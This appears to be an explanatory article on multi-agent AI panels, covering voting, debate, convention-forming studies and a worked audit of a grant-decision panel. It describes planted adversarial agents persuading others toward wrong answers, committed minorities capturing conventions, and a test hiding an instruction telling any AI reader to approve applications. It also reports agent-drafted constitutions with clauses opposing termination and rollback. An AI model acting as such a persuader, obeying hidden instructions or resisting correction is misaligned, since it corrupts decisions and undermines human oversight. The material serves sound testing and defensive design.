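When no agent is hostile, a group that votes independently loses any improvement that debate would have brought. On most of the question sets that Choi and colleagues tested, debate added little or nothing, and voting needs far fewer model calls. The loss is large when each agent holds different facts, as in the HiddenBench evacuation task. If the agents must pool facts, an operator could have them submit the facts with their sources before the vote, without arguments. A hostile agent could still invent a fact, but a false quotation from a document is easier to check than a fluent line of reasoning.

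The number of approvals required for a yes-or-no decision determines how a hostile agent can affect it. In the earlier example, five independent agents each approve good proposals 80% of the time and bad ones 25% of the time. Suppose an agent that always approves or always rejects replaces one of them.

| Approvals needed | Bad accepted, all honest | Bad accepted, one always approves | Good accepted, all honest | Good accepted, one always rejects |
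|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.4% | 26.2% | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 5.1% | 73.7% | 41.0% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 32.8% | 0% |

A unanimity rule protects against an agent that tries to get bad proposals approved, but it lets any single agent block a good one. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026) simulated the first kind of attack on five checkers that were each 70% accurate. Under unanimity, wrong approvals stayed below 1% with two compromised checkers and rose to 2.2% with three and 14.8% with four. Even without an attacker, the rule rejects two thirds of the good proposals in the table.

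Answers that a program can't count, such as reports, need a different kind of independent vote. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) uses one group of agents to write answers without communicating. A second group scores every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logic. The software combines each answer's scores using a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance from the evaluators' scores. With a single criterion, this is the ordinary median.

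In one example, eight honest evaluators gave the best answer total scores between 66 and 100, and a hostile one gave it 0. The average was 79, but the geometric median was 88. When the researchers added more hostile evaluators to the eight honest ones, the panel still chose an honest agent's answer with six hostile evaluators but not with seven.

The method answered 71 of 100 questions correctly, compared with 64 and 50 for two rules under which the group votes on one leader's proposal. Those two lower figures rest on assumptions about how good the leader's proposal would be, not on actual votes, so they are weak evidence of how large the advantage is. The hostile answers also contained advertisements and altered numbers, which made them easy to mark down. Even when no agent is hostile, the method needs a second group of capable models to do the scoring.

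### Checking answers outside the panel

Some answers can be checked without trusting any agent. In the party-venue problem, a program can substitute each candidate answer into the question and see whether the two venues cost the same. For 8 guests they cost $240 and $200, and for 10 guests they both cost $250, so 10 is right however many agents said 8. Running a test on code or looking up a quotation in its source works the same way.

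The operator's software has to run the check, because an agent that runs it can report a false result. The software also has to take its inputs from the original question, not from an agent's restatement. If an agent wrongly restates the problem as 25n = 200, a program that solves that equation will confirm the wrong answer.

Such checks are the only protection here that is clearly worthwhile even when nobody is hostile, since they also catch honest mistakes. They take some engineering and computing time, and a faulty check will reject right answers. Many questions that people would give to a panel also have no mechanical test. Ju and colleagues left the study of agents with tools to future work, so it is an open question how much a trained persuader could achieve against a panel whose answers pass through such a check.

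### Controlling who may join

An operator who runs every agent can fix the list of members and each one's model and instructions, and can have the software label each message with its true sender. In open systems, where outsiders supply agents, signatures provide some of the same protection. Jo and Park give each agent a pair of cryptographic keys so that nobody can send a message in another's name. The keys also stop one outsider from casting many votes, but only if the operator limits how many keys each outsider can get.

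A closed panel loses whatever outsiders would have contributed. In the study by Nilayam and colleagues, an honest newcomer raised the Llama panel's accuracy on hard mathematics by 29 points. Membership rules also don't detect whether an approved agent has read a document with hidden instructions.

Expelling suspects during the debate is riskier than vetting them beforehand. The monitor that Ju and colleagues used found the trained attacker in 13% of debates, but it also flagged an agent in 20.5% of the debates that had no attacker. Expelling the agents it flagged would have removed honest ones and left most of the attackers in place.

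## Decisions that have no correct answer

At ten guests, the two party venues both cost $250, and no calculation can show which one to book. Agents face similar choices when they have to settle on a file format, divide a budget or write a rule. An operator can't judge such a decision by its accuracy, but can still ask for three other things:

- The group is stable. It reaches the same result when it starts again from the same views, and keeps to it afterwards.
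- The result is fair to the starting views. It depends on what the members wanted before they influenced one another, and each member counts equally.
- The group resists capture, so a few members can't impose their choice on the rest.

These aims can conflict. A group that always follows its majority is stable, but it will stay with a majority that a few agents faked early on. Drawing lots between the venues is fair to an evenly divided group, but a second draw may pick a different venue.

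An operator who runs all the agents can count their votes under one of the voting rules described earlier. Most experiments on conventions instead test whether agents come to agree on their own, without a vote count. These experiments help predict what happens when agents see one another's choices before voting, or when agents with different owners meet and nobody is in charge.

### The majority force

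In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; a version appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia assigned one arbitrary option to half the agents and another to the rest. At each step, the software picked an agent at random, showed it the current options of all the other agents, and asked it which option to support. The prompt didn't mention agreement. The agent had no memory and wasn't shown its own current option. The researchers used the letters k and z as the options instead of "yes" and "no", because models strongly prefer "yes", and swapped the letters at random to cancel any small preference that remained.

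In groups of 50, agents running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus all ended on the same option in each of 20 runs, while agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did.

One curve describes nearly all the models. If $N_+$ agents support one option and $N_-$ the other, let $m = (N_+ - N_-)/N$. An agent then picks the first option with probability

$$P(m) = \tfrac12\left[1 + \tanh(\beta m)\right]$$

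The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. $\beta$ is the majority force. When it is 0, the agent picks either side with equal probability, and at high values it nearly always joins the larger side. The table shows how likely the agent is to join majorities of different sizes.

| Majority force | 60% majority | 80% majority | Everyone else agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 65% | 73% |
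| 1 | 59.9% | 77% | 88% |
| 2 | 69% | 92% | 98.2% |
| 3 | 77% | 97% | 99.8% |

When the majority force is 1 or less, a majority attracts a smaller share of the agents than it already has, so it shrinks towards an even split. When the force is above 1, a small majority grows.

Unanimity requires a stronger force. An agent that sees everyone else agree still picks the other option with a probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$. A group of $N$ agents therefore has about $Ne^{-2\beta}$ dissenters at any time, and this number falls to one when

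$$\beta = \tfrac12 \ln N$$

The threshold is 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold from the size of the group's random fluctuations. For most models, the majority force also weakens as the list of agents gets longer, so each model has a critical size above which full agreement becomes very unlikely. They estimate this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried.

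A group above its critical size can still mostly agree. With 50 agents and a majority force of 1.5, about 93% end up on the same side, so an operator who counts votes would get a clear result. The comparison with human groups in the paper's title is loose because it relies on Dunbar's number, an estimate that a person can maintain about 200 relationships. That is a different ability from agreeing on one of two letters.

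The agents had nothing to go on except the list, so the experiment can't show whether they would give up a view of their own. Two later studies by members of the same team tested that, one with simple pictures and the other with opinions. In the picture study, *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026), models that judged the pictures correctly alone often gave the wrong answer after reading that others had, much as in the Asch-type tests described earlier.

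### Groups stuck on the side they would not choose

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran the same procedure with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, such as globalism and nationalism. Models favour one side of many such pairs, so the curve needs a second number, the bias $h$:

$$P(m) = \tfrac12\left[1 + \tanh(\beta(m + h))\right]$$

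When the majority is on the side the model disfavours, $m$ and $h$ have opposite signs and the outcome depends on which is stronger. Starting from an even split, groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents always came to favour classifying people by gender identity rather than biological sex. When 70% of the agents started out favouring biological sex, some groups moved to the model's preferred view and others away from it. When 90% did, virtually all stayed there. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups using the same model came to favour renewable energy from any starting point.

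A group can remain stuck on its disfavoured side if the bias is smaller than

$$h_c = \sqrt{1-\tfrac1\beta} - \tfrac1\beta\,\mathrm{artanh}\sqrt{1-\tfrac1\beta}$$

For a majority force of 2, this limit is 0.27, and an agent with that bias picks its favoured side 74% of the time when it sees an even split. For a majority force of 3, the limit is 0.43, and the agent picks its favoured side 93% of the time. The more strongly agents follow the majority, the stronger their own preference must be for the group to recover from a bad start. More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell below the limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a small Gemini 2.5 model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini.

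The researchers call a stuck group "misaligned", meaning only that it holds the opposite of what it would have chosen from an even start. The experiment shows that a group's result may not match its members' preferences, which is unfair to the starting views. Press reports described the agents as adopting unsafe values, but the experiment does not show that agents would agree as a group to something harmful. The agents named opinions without acting on them, and the 100 pairs they chose from include pizza and pasta.

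A temporary intrusion can have the same effect as a bad start. In one experiment, 35 agents that never changed their view joined a Gemma group of 50, and the group moved to its disfavoured side on the gender question. It stayed there after the 35 had left. No agent remembered them, but each still saw a list on which the others held that view, and this kept the group from moving back. On the energy question, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. For some opinion pairs, fewer than one stubborn agent for every ten regular ones was enough, but the 35 newcomers made up 41% of the enlarged group. Removing intruders may not undo their influence, so a panel that has had an intrusion should start again from private answers.

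### Conventions that nobody preferred

Agents can also form a convention without ever seeing the whole group. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested this with a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). Two agents at a time each choose a letter, and both gain 100 points if the letters match or lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters and doesn't know that it belongs to a larger group. With 24 agents and ten letters, groups running on each of four models settled on a single letter, as did groups of up to 200.

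A group's choice of letter could be biased even when single agents had no preference. Llama 3.1 70B, offered Q and M, chose M in 50.8% of its first moves, yet its groups favoured M. The bias arose from how agents responded to failure. After one mismatch, an agent nearly always switched to its partner's letter, so after a second it had usually failed once with each. An agent that had tried M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, but one that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. By the third encounter, 56% of choices were M, and each success with M made agents more likely to choose it again.

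Testing one agent at a time would miss this bias, and testing a small group may miss it too. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measured four models' response probabilities for each possible memory and used them to simulate groups of many sizes. When the choice was between "straight" and "gay", a single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight", but groups of six or more moved to "gay". When it was between "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his", although the models' individual preferences were nearly identical.

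Larger groups were also more predictable. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. The outcome is then stable, but it does not necessarily reflect the agents' initial preferences. An operator who relies on agents to form a convention should test them in groups of the same size as those it will deploy.

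### How few agents can overturn a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues then started with groups that fully agreed on one of two letters and added committed agents that always used the other. The share of committed agents needed to change the group's convention ranged from 2% to 67%. In a comparable experiment with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough.

Llama 3 70B groups switched letters with the smallest share of committed agents, roughly one in a group of 48, and groups of the older Llama 2 70B required the largest. The researchers used a shorter memory and a somewhat different test for Llama 3 70B, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. It took a larger minority to move a group off the letter it favoured than off the other one. Llama 3.1 70B groups abandoned the letter they favoured less even without committed agents.

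A group can therefore look resistant to capture because the test minority pushed against the model's own tendency. The same number of agents might succeed by pushing the other way, so a test should try both directions. Agents in this game gained points only by matching their partners, so they had no reason to keep using a letter once their partners stopped. A group might keep a rule longer if its members had reasons for it.

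### Stronger models set the convention

All of these groups ran on a single model. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed a large, a medium and a small model from the same family, with eight agents of each. The agents chose among three meaningless labels, with no reward for agreeing. Each agent began with a memory of 20 entries, all containing its own model's label, and every label it received replaced the oldest entry.

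In all seven model families, the group most often adopted the strongest model's label. In groups with 12 agents from each of two models, the larger model's label won 67% of the time for GPT-5 and Gemma 4, 81% for Claude 5 and 83% for Qwen 3.5. When three models of similar size came from different families, their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, close to chance.

The researchers explain this with an "assertion strength" $w$ for each model. If $x_k$ is label $k$'s average share of what the agents say, and $w_k$ is the strength of the model that started with it, then

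$$\frac{dx_k}{d\tau} = x_k\Big(w_k x_k - \sum_l w_l x_l^2\Big)$$

One unit of $\tau$ is the time it takes to replace an agent's whole memory. For Gemma 4, the fitted strengths are 3.44 for the largest model, 3.19 for the medium one and 2.52 for the smallest. When each label has a third of the total, the equation predicts that the largest model's label will initially grow at a rate of 13% per unit of $\tau$ and the medium model's at 5%, while the smallest model's will shrink at 18%. The largest model's label won 78% of the actual Gemma trials.

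A model with a high $w$ repeats the most common label in its memory at a rate higher than that label's share of the memory. A large model therefore keeps repeating its own label for longer than a small one does as other labels come in. The models exchange no arguments, and the large model has no better information.

Unequal models are a problem for any group in which agents represent different parties. If one department's agent runs on a leading model and another's on a cheap one, the first department may get its way more often for no good reason. Giving every party the same model would remove this advantage, and so would counting private ballots.

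### Agreement when interests compete

In the naming games, no agent gains more from one label than from another. In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, Dolan (2026) quotes De Marzo as expecting goals or rewards to make coordination easier. That may hold for shared goals, but competing goals can prevent agreement.

In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) had 36 agents choose red or blue for up to 50 rounds. In most games, half the agents preferred each colour. Each agent earned £0.20 if all 36 agreed on its preferred colour, £0.15 if they agreed on the other, and nothing if they didn't agree. Each agent saw only its neighbours' choices, and in some games it could also send messages.

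Six open models, including Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large, reached agreement in 165 of 2,160 games, or 7.6%. In similar experiments, people had agreed in 18% to 95% of games, depending on the conditions. ChatGPT 5.6-sol agreed in 129 of 180 games, or 71%. The researchers attribute its success to less stubbornness, a stronger tendency to follow the majority, and messages that gave its neighbours more information about the choices around it.

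The network's layout could cancel these advantages. ChatGPT agents never reached agreement when they were arranged in nine tight cliques of four with few links between them and could not send messages, but they agreed in 86% of their other 150 games. Among the open models, Mistral Large and the small Qwen 2.5 3B did as well as or better than people in one type of network when agents could message the whole group.

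Clustering also divides agents that have no competing interests. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026), 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents played the naming game, each with three fixed neighbours. More rival letters stayed in use in clustered or centralised networks than in well-mixed ones. With a longer memory, agents in these networks settled sooner but stayed divided between different letters.

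An operator could avoid most of these failures by having software draw the colour at random and tell everyone. If the agents complied, each would earn £0.175 on average. At a success rate of 7.6%, each would earn just over a penny. A random draw is fair only when the two sides are equal, however. Jones and colleagues ran one condition in which the five best-connected agents preferred red and the other 31 preferred blue. Agreement on blue would pay the group £6.95 in total and agreement on red £5.65, yet both would count as consensus. The success rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the group adopted the preference of a few well-connected agents.

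### Agents that write a constitution

Rules are harder to agree on than colours because the agents also have to come up with the options. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) held 40 assemblies that each drafted a constitution for an imagined community of AI agents. Each assembly had a neutral Secretary and members with roles such as Idealist, Pragmatist, Libertarian and Communitarian. Half of the experimental conditions added an opponent called the Hegemon. The assemblies debated and voted on each clause, but within each assembly, one model played every role.

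The assemblies produced 627 clauses and agreed on a core that included protection from arbitrary termination, a guaranteed minimum of computing resources and fair procedures. All 40 drafts prohibited "digital slavery". Almost nobody except the Hegemon voted against these core provisions.

That near-unanimity is weak evidence of a compromise between different interests, since the Libertarian and the Communitarian were the same model with different instructions. The choice of model also strongly affected what the assemblies wrote about. Assemblies run on Z-AI's model devoted half their clauses to freedom of thought and expression, compared with 12% for those run on GPT-OSS. Ricaud and Galushko also report occasional sycophancy and "persona collapse", in which a character loses its distinct position. When an assigned critic stops objecting, a draft looks more widely supported than it is, so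 an operator should check that critics still object before treating their votes as independent.

Most of the clauses combined familiar legal ideas with technical terms. For example, one draft turned the privacy of the home into an encrypted memory space to which only the agent holds the key. A few went further, such as one that treats restoring an agent to an earlier version as a harm requiring its consent. But the agents rarely worked out what such ideas would change. They several times mentioned the right to modify oneself, but treated it like human learning and didn't develop it further. They included provisions about humans only when the task called for them. Ricaud and Galushko conclude that such assemblies can assist people who write laws but can't replace them.

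None of these agents represented a person, and the results affected nobody. The agents in the colour game preferred red only because, according to their prompt, it paid five pence more. An agent that represents a neighbourhood or a department would also have to state its people's wishes correctly and know which of those wishes they would give up in exchange for others. Agents could agree quickly, resist a hostile minority and still make a decision that the people they represent would reject.

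## Testing a panel before relying on it

Suppose a council wants five agents to decide whether applications for a home-repair grant meet its rules. Each agent reads an application and answers yes or no with reasons. The agents then debate for three rounds, reading everyone's latest replies in each round, and the majority's final answer is the decision. The council has 460 past applications whose correct outcome its staff have checked. This example and its figures are invented, but the published results mentioned alongside it are real.

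*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, and not to tune prompts on the questions they use for the final score. The guidance comes from nine countries and the European Union, through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It doesn't cover agents or deliberate attacks, so the council's tester has to add tests for both.

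The tester keeps 60 applications for tuning and 400 for the test, and writes down two limits in advance. Debate must gain at least 5 percentage points over an alternative that costs no more, and one bad agent may overturn at most 10% of correct decisions.

The council wants to use these 400 applications to estimate accuracy on future ones. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population they represent. The second estimate has a larger margin of error because a different sample would have given a different score. The 400 should therefore be a random sample of recent applications rather than interesting ones.

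### Counting the cost

The five agents make 20 calls, five for their first answers and 15 over three rounds of debate. A fair comparison is therefore a vote of 20 independent answers, four from each agent. Another is the best single model with the same budget, used for either 20 answers or longer reasoning. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) found that one small model with ten times the usual output allowance did as well as a ten-agent debate or better, while using far fewer tokens.

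Debating agents use more tokens than agents that answer independently with the same number of calls, because they also read one another's replies. If $n$ agents debate for $R$ rounds and each reads all $n$ previous replies of $m$ tokens, the extra reading comes to $Rn^2m$ tokens. The table assumes that the application and the rules take up 1,000 tokens and each reply 250.

| Tokens per application | 20 independent answers | Debate |
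|---|---|---|
| Reading the application and rules | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Reading replies | 0 | 18,750 |
| Writing | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Total | 25,000 | 43,750 |

The debate would use as many tokens as 35 independent answers. If the question were only 100 tokens long, the debate would use 3.7 times as many tokens as the vote. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* reports that debates used 2.3 to 4.1 times as many tokens as a vote of nine samples, although agents wrote about the same amount in both. The difference in price is usually smaller, since many providers charge more for each token written than for each token read. If a written token cost five times as much as a read one, the council's debate would cost 1.4 times as much as the vote.

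Reading other agents' answers can also leave a debating agent too few tokens to reason. If the council caps each call at 3,000 tokens, including what the agent reads, an independent voter has 2,000 left for its answer and a debating agent has 750. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) measured this effect with small open models in *Think More or Read More?*. Voting beat debate by 42 points when each call had 1,200 tokens, but by less than one point at 6,000. The tester should check that no reply was cut short before attributing a bad result to the debate.

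### Comparing the two on the same questions

The tester runs both methods on all 400 applications.

| | Vote of 20 right | Vote of 20 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate right | 290 | 42 |
| Debate wrong | 30 | 38 |

Debate is right on 83% and the vote on 80%. The 328 applications on which both were right or both were wrong don't help to show which method is better. That leaves 72. If the methods were equally good, each of these would be like a coin toss, and debate would win about 36 of them, give or take 4.2 (the standard deviation, half the square root of 72). It won 42, which is 1.41 standard deviations more. McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) calls the standard one for such comparisons, puts this in one formula. If $b$ and $c$ are the numbers of questions that only one method got right,

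$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{42-30}{\sqrt{72}} = 1.41$$

By convention, a difference counts as established when $z$ is at least 1.96. If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would still appear in about one test in six. The 95% confidence interval for debate's gain runs from −1 to +7 points, so the test doesn't establish a gain, but it doesn't rule out a gain of 5 points either.

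Treating the two scores as if they came from different sets of questions would give a $z$ of only 1.09. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing scores question by question, because the same questions tend to be hard for different methods and pairing removes that shared variation.

How many applications would settle the matter? Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number needed to detect a true gap $\delta$ 80% of the time. If the methods disagree on a share $d$ of the questions, it is

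$$N = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $d$ is 72/400, or 0.18. Reliably detecting a 3-point gap takes about 1,560 applications, and detecting the 5-point gap the council asked for takes about 560. With 400, the tester can reliably detect only gaps of about 6 points or more. The calculation helps to plan the next test, but it isn't evidence that the 3-point gap is real. Miller's example needs only 969 questions for a 3-point gap because it assumes scores that vary less.

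Small gaps are hard to detect outside panels too. Kotawala checked 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard, and in every one with a gap of 2 points or less, the test was too small to detect the gap reliably.

The required number can be larger if applications come in groups, for instance when one adviser fills in several. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.1 within them, it grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4, to almost 2,200 for the 3-point gap. It can also be larger if the tester has tried many versions of the debate. After ten versions, the best one should have to reach a $z$ of about 2.8 instead of 1.96, because one of ten will often look good by luck.

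If no more applications are available, running each method several times on the same applications helps up to a point. In Miller's example with 198 questions, taking ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The tester has to average the answers to each question first, because repeated answers can't be counted as separate questions. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, because this changes the model's behaviour.

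### Before and after the debate

The tester has kept every agent's first and last answer, 2,000 of each, and sorts them into the four kinds of change:

| | Right after debate | Wrong after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right before debate | 1,400 | 100 |
| Wrong before debate | 240 | 260 |

During debate, agents corrected wrong answers more than twice as often as they abandoned right ones, and the average agent's accuracy rose from 75% to 82%. But 144 of the 240 corrections came on applications where the majority was already right, so they changed no decision. Compared with a vote on the five agents' first answers, debate corrected 30 decisions and made 18 right ones wrong.

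To calculate the error correlation, the tester counts how often two agents were both wrong. Before the debate, this happened for 12% of pairs. Independent agents that are each wrong 25% of the time would both be wrong in 6.25% of cases. Dividing the difference between the two percentages by 0.25 × 0.75 gives a correlation of 0.30. The same calculation after the debate gives 0.91.

| | Before debate | After debate |
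|---|---|---|
| Majority right | 80% | 83% |
| Error correlation | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| Effective votes | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Unanimous decisions | 186 | 377 |
| Unanimous but wrong | 16 | 64 |

The agents have mostly converged, and 94% of decisions are unanimous. Someone who saw only the final votes might trust these decisions more, but a unanimous decision is now wrong 17% of the time, compared with 9% before. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports the same pattern in a real panel, where debate raised the majority's accuracy from 91.8% to 92.4% but also increased unanimous errors from 8 to 22.

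This matters if the council wants staff to review doubtful cases. Before the debate, the agents split three to two on 94 of the 400 applications. If staff decide all of those correctly, 40 errors remain. After the debate, only 23 applications have any dissent, and reviewing them leaves 64 errors. The council could debate every case and still use the agents' first answers to choose which ones to review, which would leave 34 errors, six fewer than with no debate.

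The tester should also have the agents recheck their answers alone for three rounds, because some changes come from being asked again. On hard arithmetic, Bertalanič and Fortuna found that a small Qwen model scored 26% in one attempt and 59% after a ten-agent debate, but 61% when the agents revised alone. The same control can show whether agents converged because they read each other's answers. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three agents were worth at most 1.07 effective votes after twelve rounds of debate, and 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of reflecting separately.

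### Planting a bad agent

Next, the tester draws 100 applications from the 302 that both the first vote and the debate decided correctly, and replaces one agent with either a mistaken agent or an adversarial one. The mistaken agent honestly follows an altered copy of the rules that leads to the wrong answer. The adversarial agent is told which answer is wrong and instructed to persuade the others to accept it. It has the same length limit as the others, as in the tests by Nilayam and colleagues, so that it can't win them over just by writing more. The tester also reads its first replies, because some models don't follow instructions to argue for a falsehood.

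The table gives the number of decisions that changed from right to wrong, counting only the decisions the council would act on. The flip rate also counts questions where an honest agent gave in but the council's decision did not change.

| Planted agent | First vote of five | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| None, debate run again | 0 | 4 |
| Mistaken | 7 | 12 |
| Adversarial, its message listed first | 7 | 24 |
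| Adversarial, its message listed last | 7 | 33 |
| Adversarial, summarising the others' messages | 7 | 46 |

The first row is necessary because rerunning a debate can change its outcome even with no bad agent in it. The vote column can be calculated without new model calls. A wrong ballot overturns a correct decision only if the agents split three to two and the replaced agent was one of the three. That split occurred on 36 of the 302 applications, so replacing one agent at random should overturn about 22 decisions (36 × 3/5), or 7% of the total. The last row tests a layout in which one agent summarises the replies so that the others have less to read.

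Message order is worth testing separately because published findings on its effect differ. In the two-sided debates of *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. *When Order Matters* cites a study in which later viewpoints had more influence. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tried all six speaking orders of three agents and found that order shifted their early attitudes but mostly not their final ones.

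The council's tester can apply McNemar's test again. The adversary succeeded on 17 applications only when listed last and on 8 only when listed first, so $z$ is 9/√25 = 1.8, which isn't enough to show that order matters. The tester should therefore plan for the worse figure, 33%, which has a margin of error of about 9 points. Shuffling the messages in every round would at least stop an attacker from choosing its position.

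### No failures in 100 trials

An instruction hidden in an application can reach all five agents even if they never debate. To test this, the tester takes 100 applications that break the rules and hides in each a sentence telling any AI that reads it to approve. The panel, now deciding by its first vote, approves none of them.

This doesn't show that the attack never works. If it succeeds with probability $p$ each time, the chance of no success in 100 independent trials is $(1-p)^{100}$. For a true rate of 1%, that is 37%, so a clean result would be unremarkable. For 3%, it is just under 5%. Testers usually take the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance as the upper limit:

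$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the trick never works in 100 trials, the upper limit on its success rate is about 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 trials without a success. If 200 applicants a year tried the trick, a 3% success rate would mean six wrongly approved grants.

The limit also applies only to the attack the tester tried. A hundred applications with the same hidden sentence test the panel against only that sentence, and an applicant may write a more effective one. In Ju and colleagues' study, a model trained to persuade did far more damage than the same model given only instructions, so a panel's success against a simple attack is weak evidence that it would withstand a determined attacker.

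### What the council should do

The council should drop the debate. It did not show the 5-point gain, and it uses 1.75 times as many tokens as the vote of 20. An adversary also overturned up to a third of its correct decisions, well over the 10% limit. A vote on the five first answers was as accurate as the vote of 20 and stayed within that limit. Even if debate had shown a clear gain, the council might have rejected it because of the attack results, unless the council controlled every agent and everything the agents read.

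Other results would have been reasons to change the panel. If the best single model had clearly beaten the vote on the same budget, the council should have used that model instead. If the first answers had been worth little more than one effective vote, it should have replaced members that repeated one another's mistakes before paying for additional members. If one wrong ballot had been enough to overturn the result in 15% of decisions, it should have added members or sent close votes to staff.

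The council should not let the panel turn people down on its own. Even if staff correctly decide every three-to-two split, 40 of the other 306 decisions are wrong, or about one in eight. Nothing in the audit would help staff find those 40, because at least four agents agreed on each. The panel could still sort applications for staff who make the final decisions. An organisation with no checked cases can't measure any of these rates, so it has to check some cases first.

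The tester should keep the full record of the audit, including each model's version, provider and settings. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. If one of the five models changes, the council needs to repeat the tests with the 400 applications and the planted agents.
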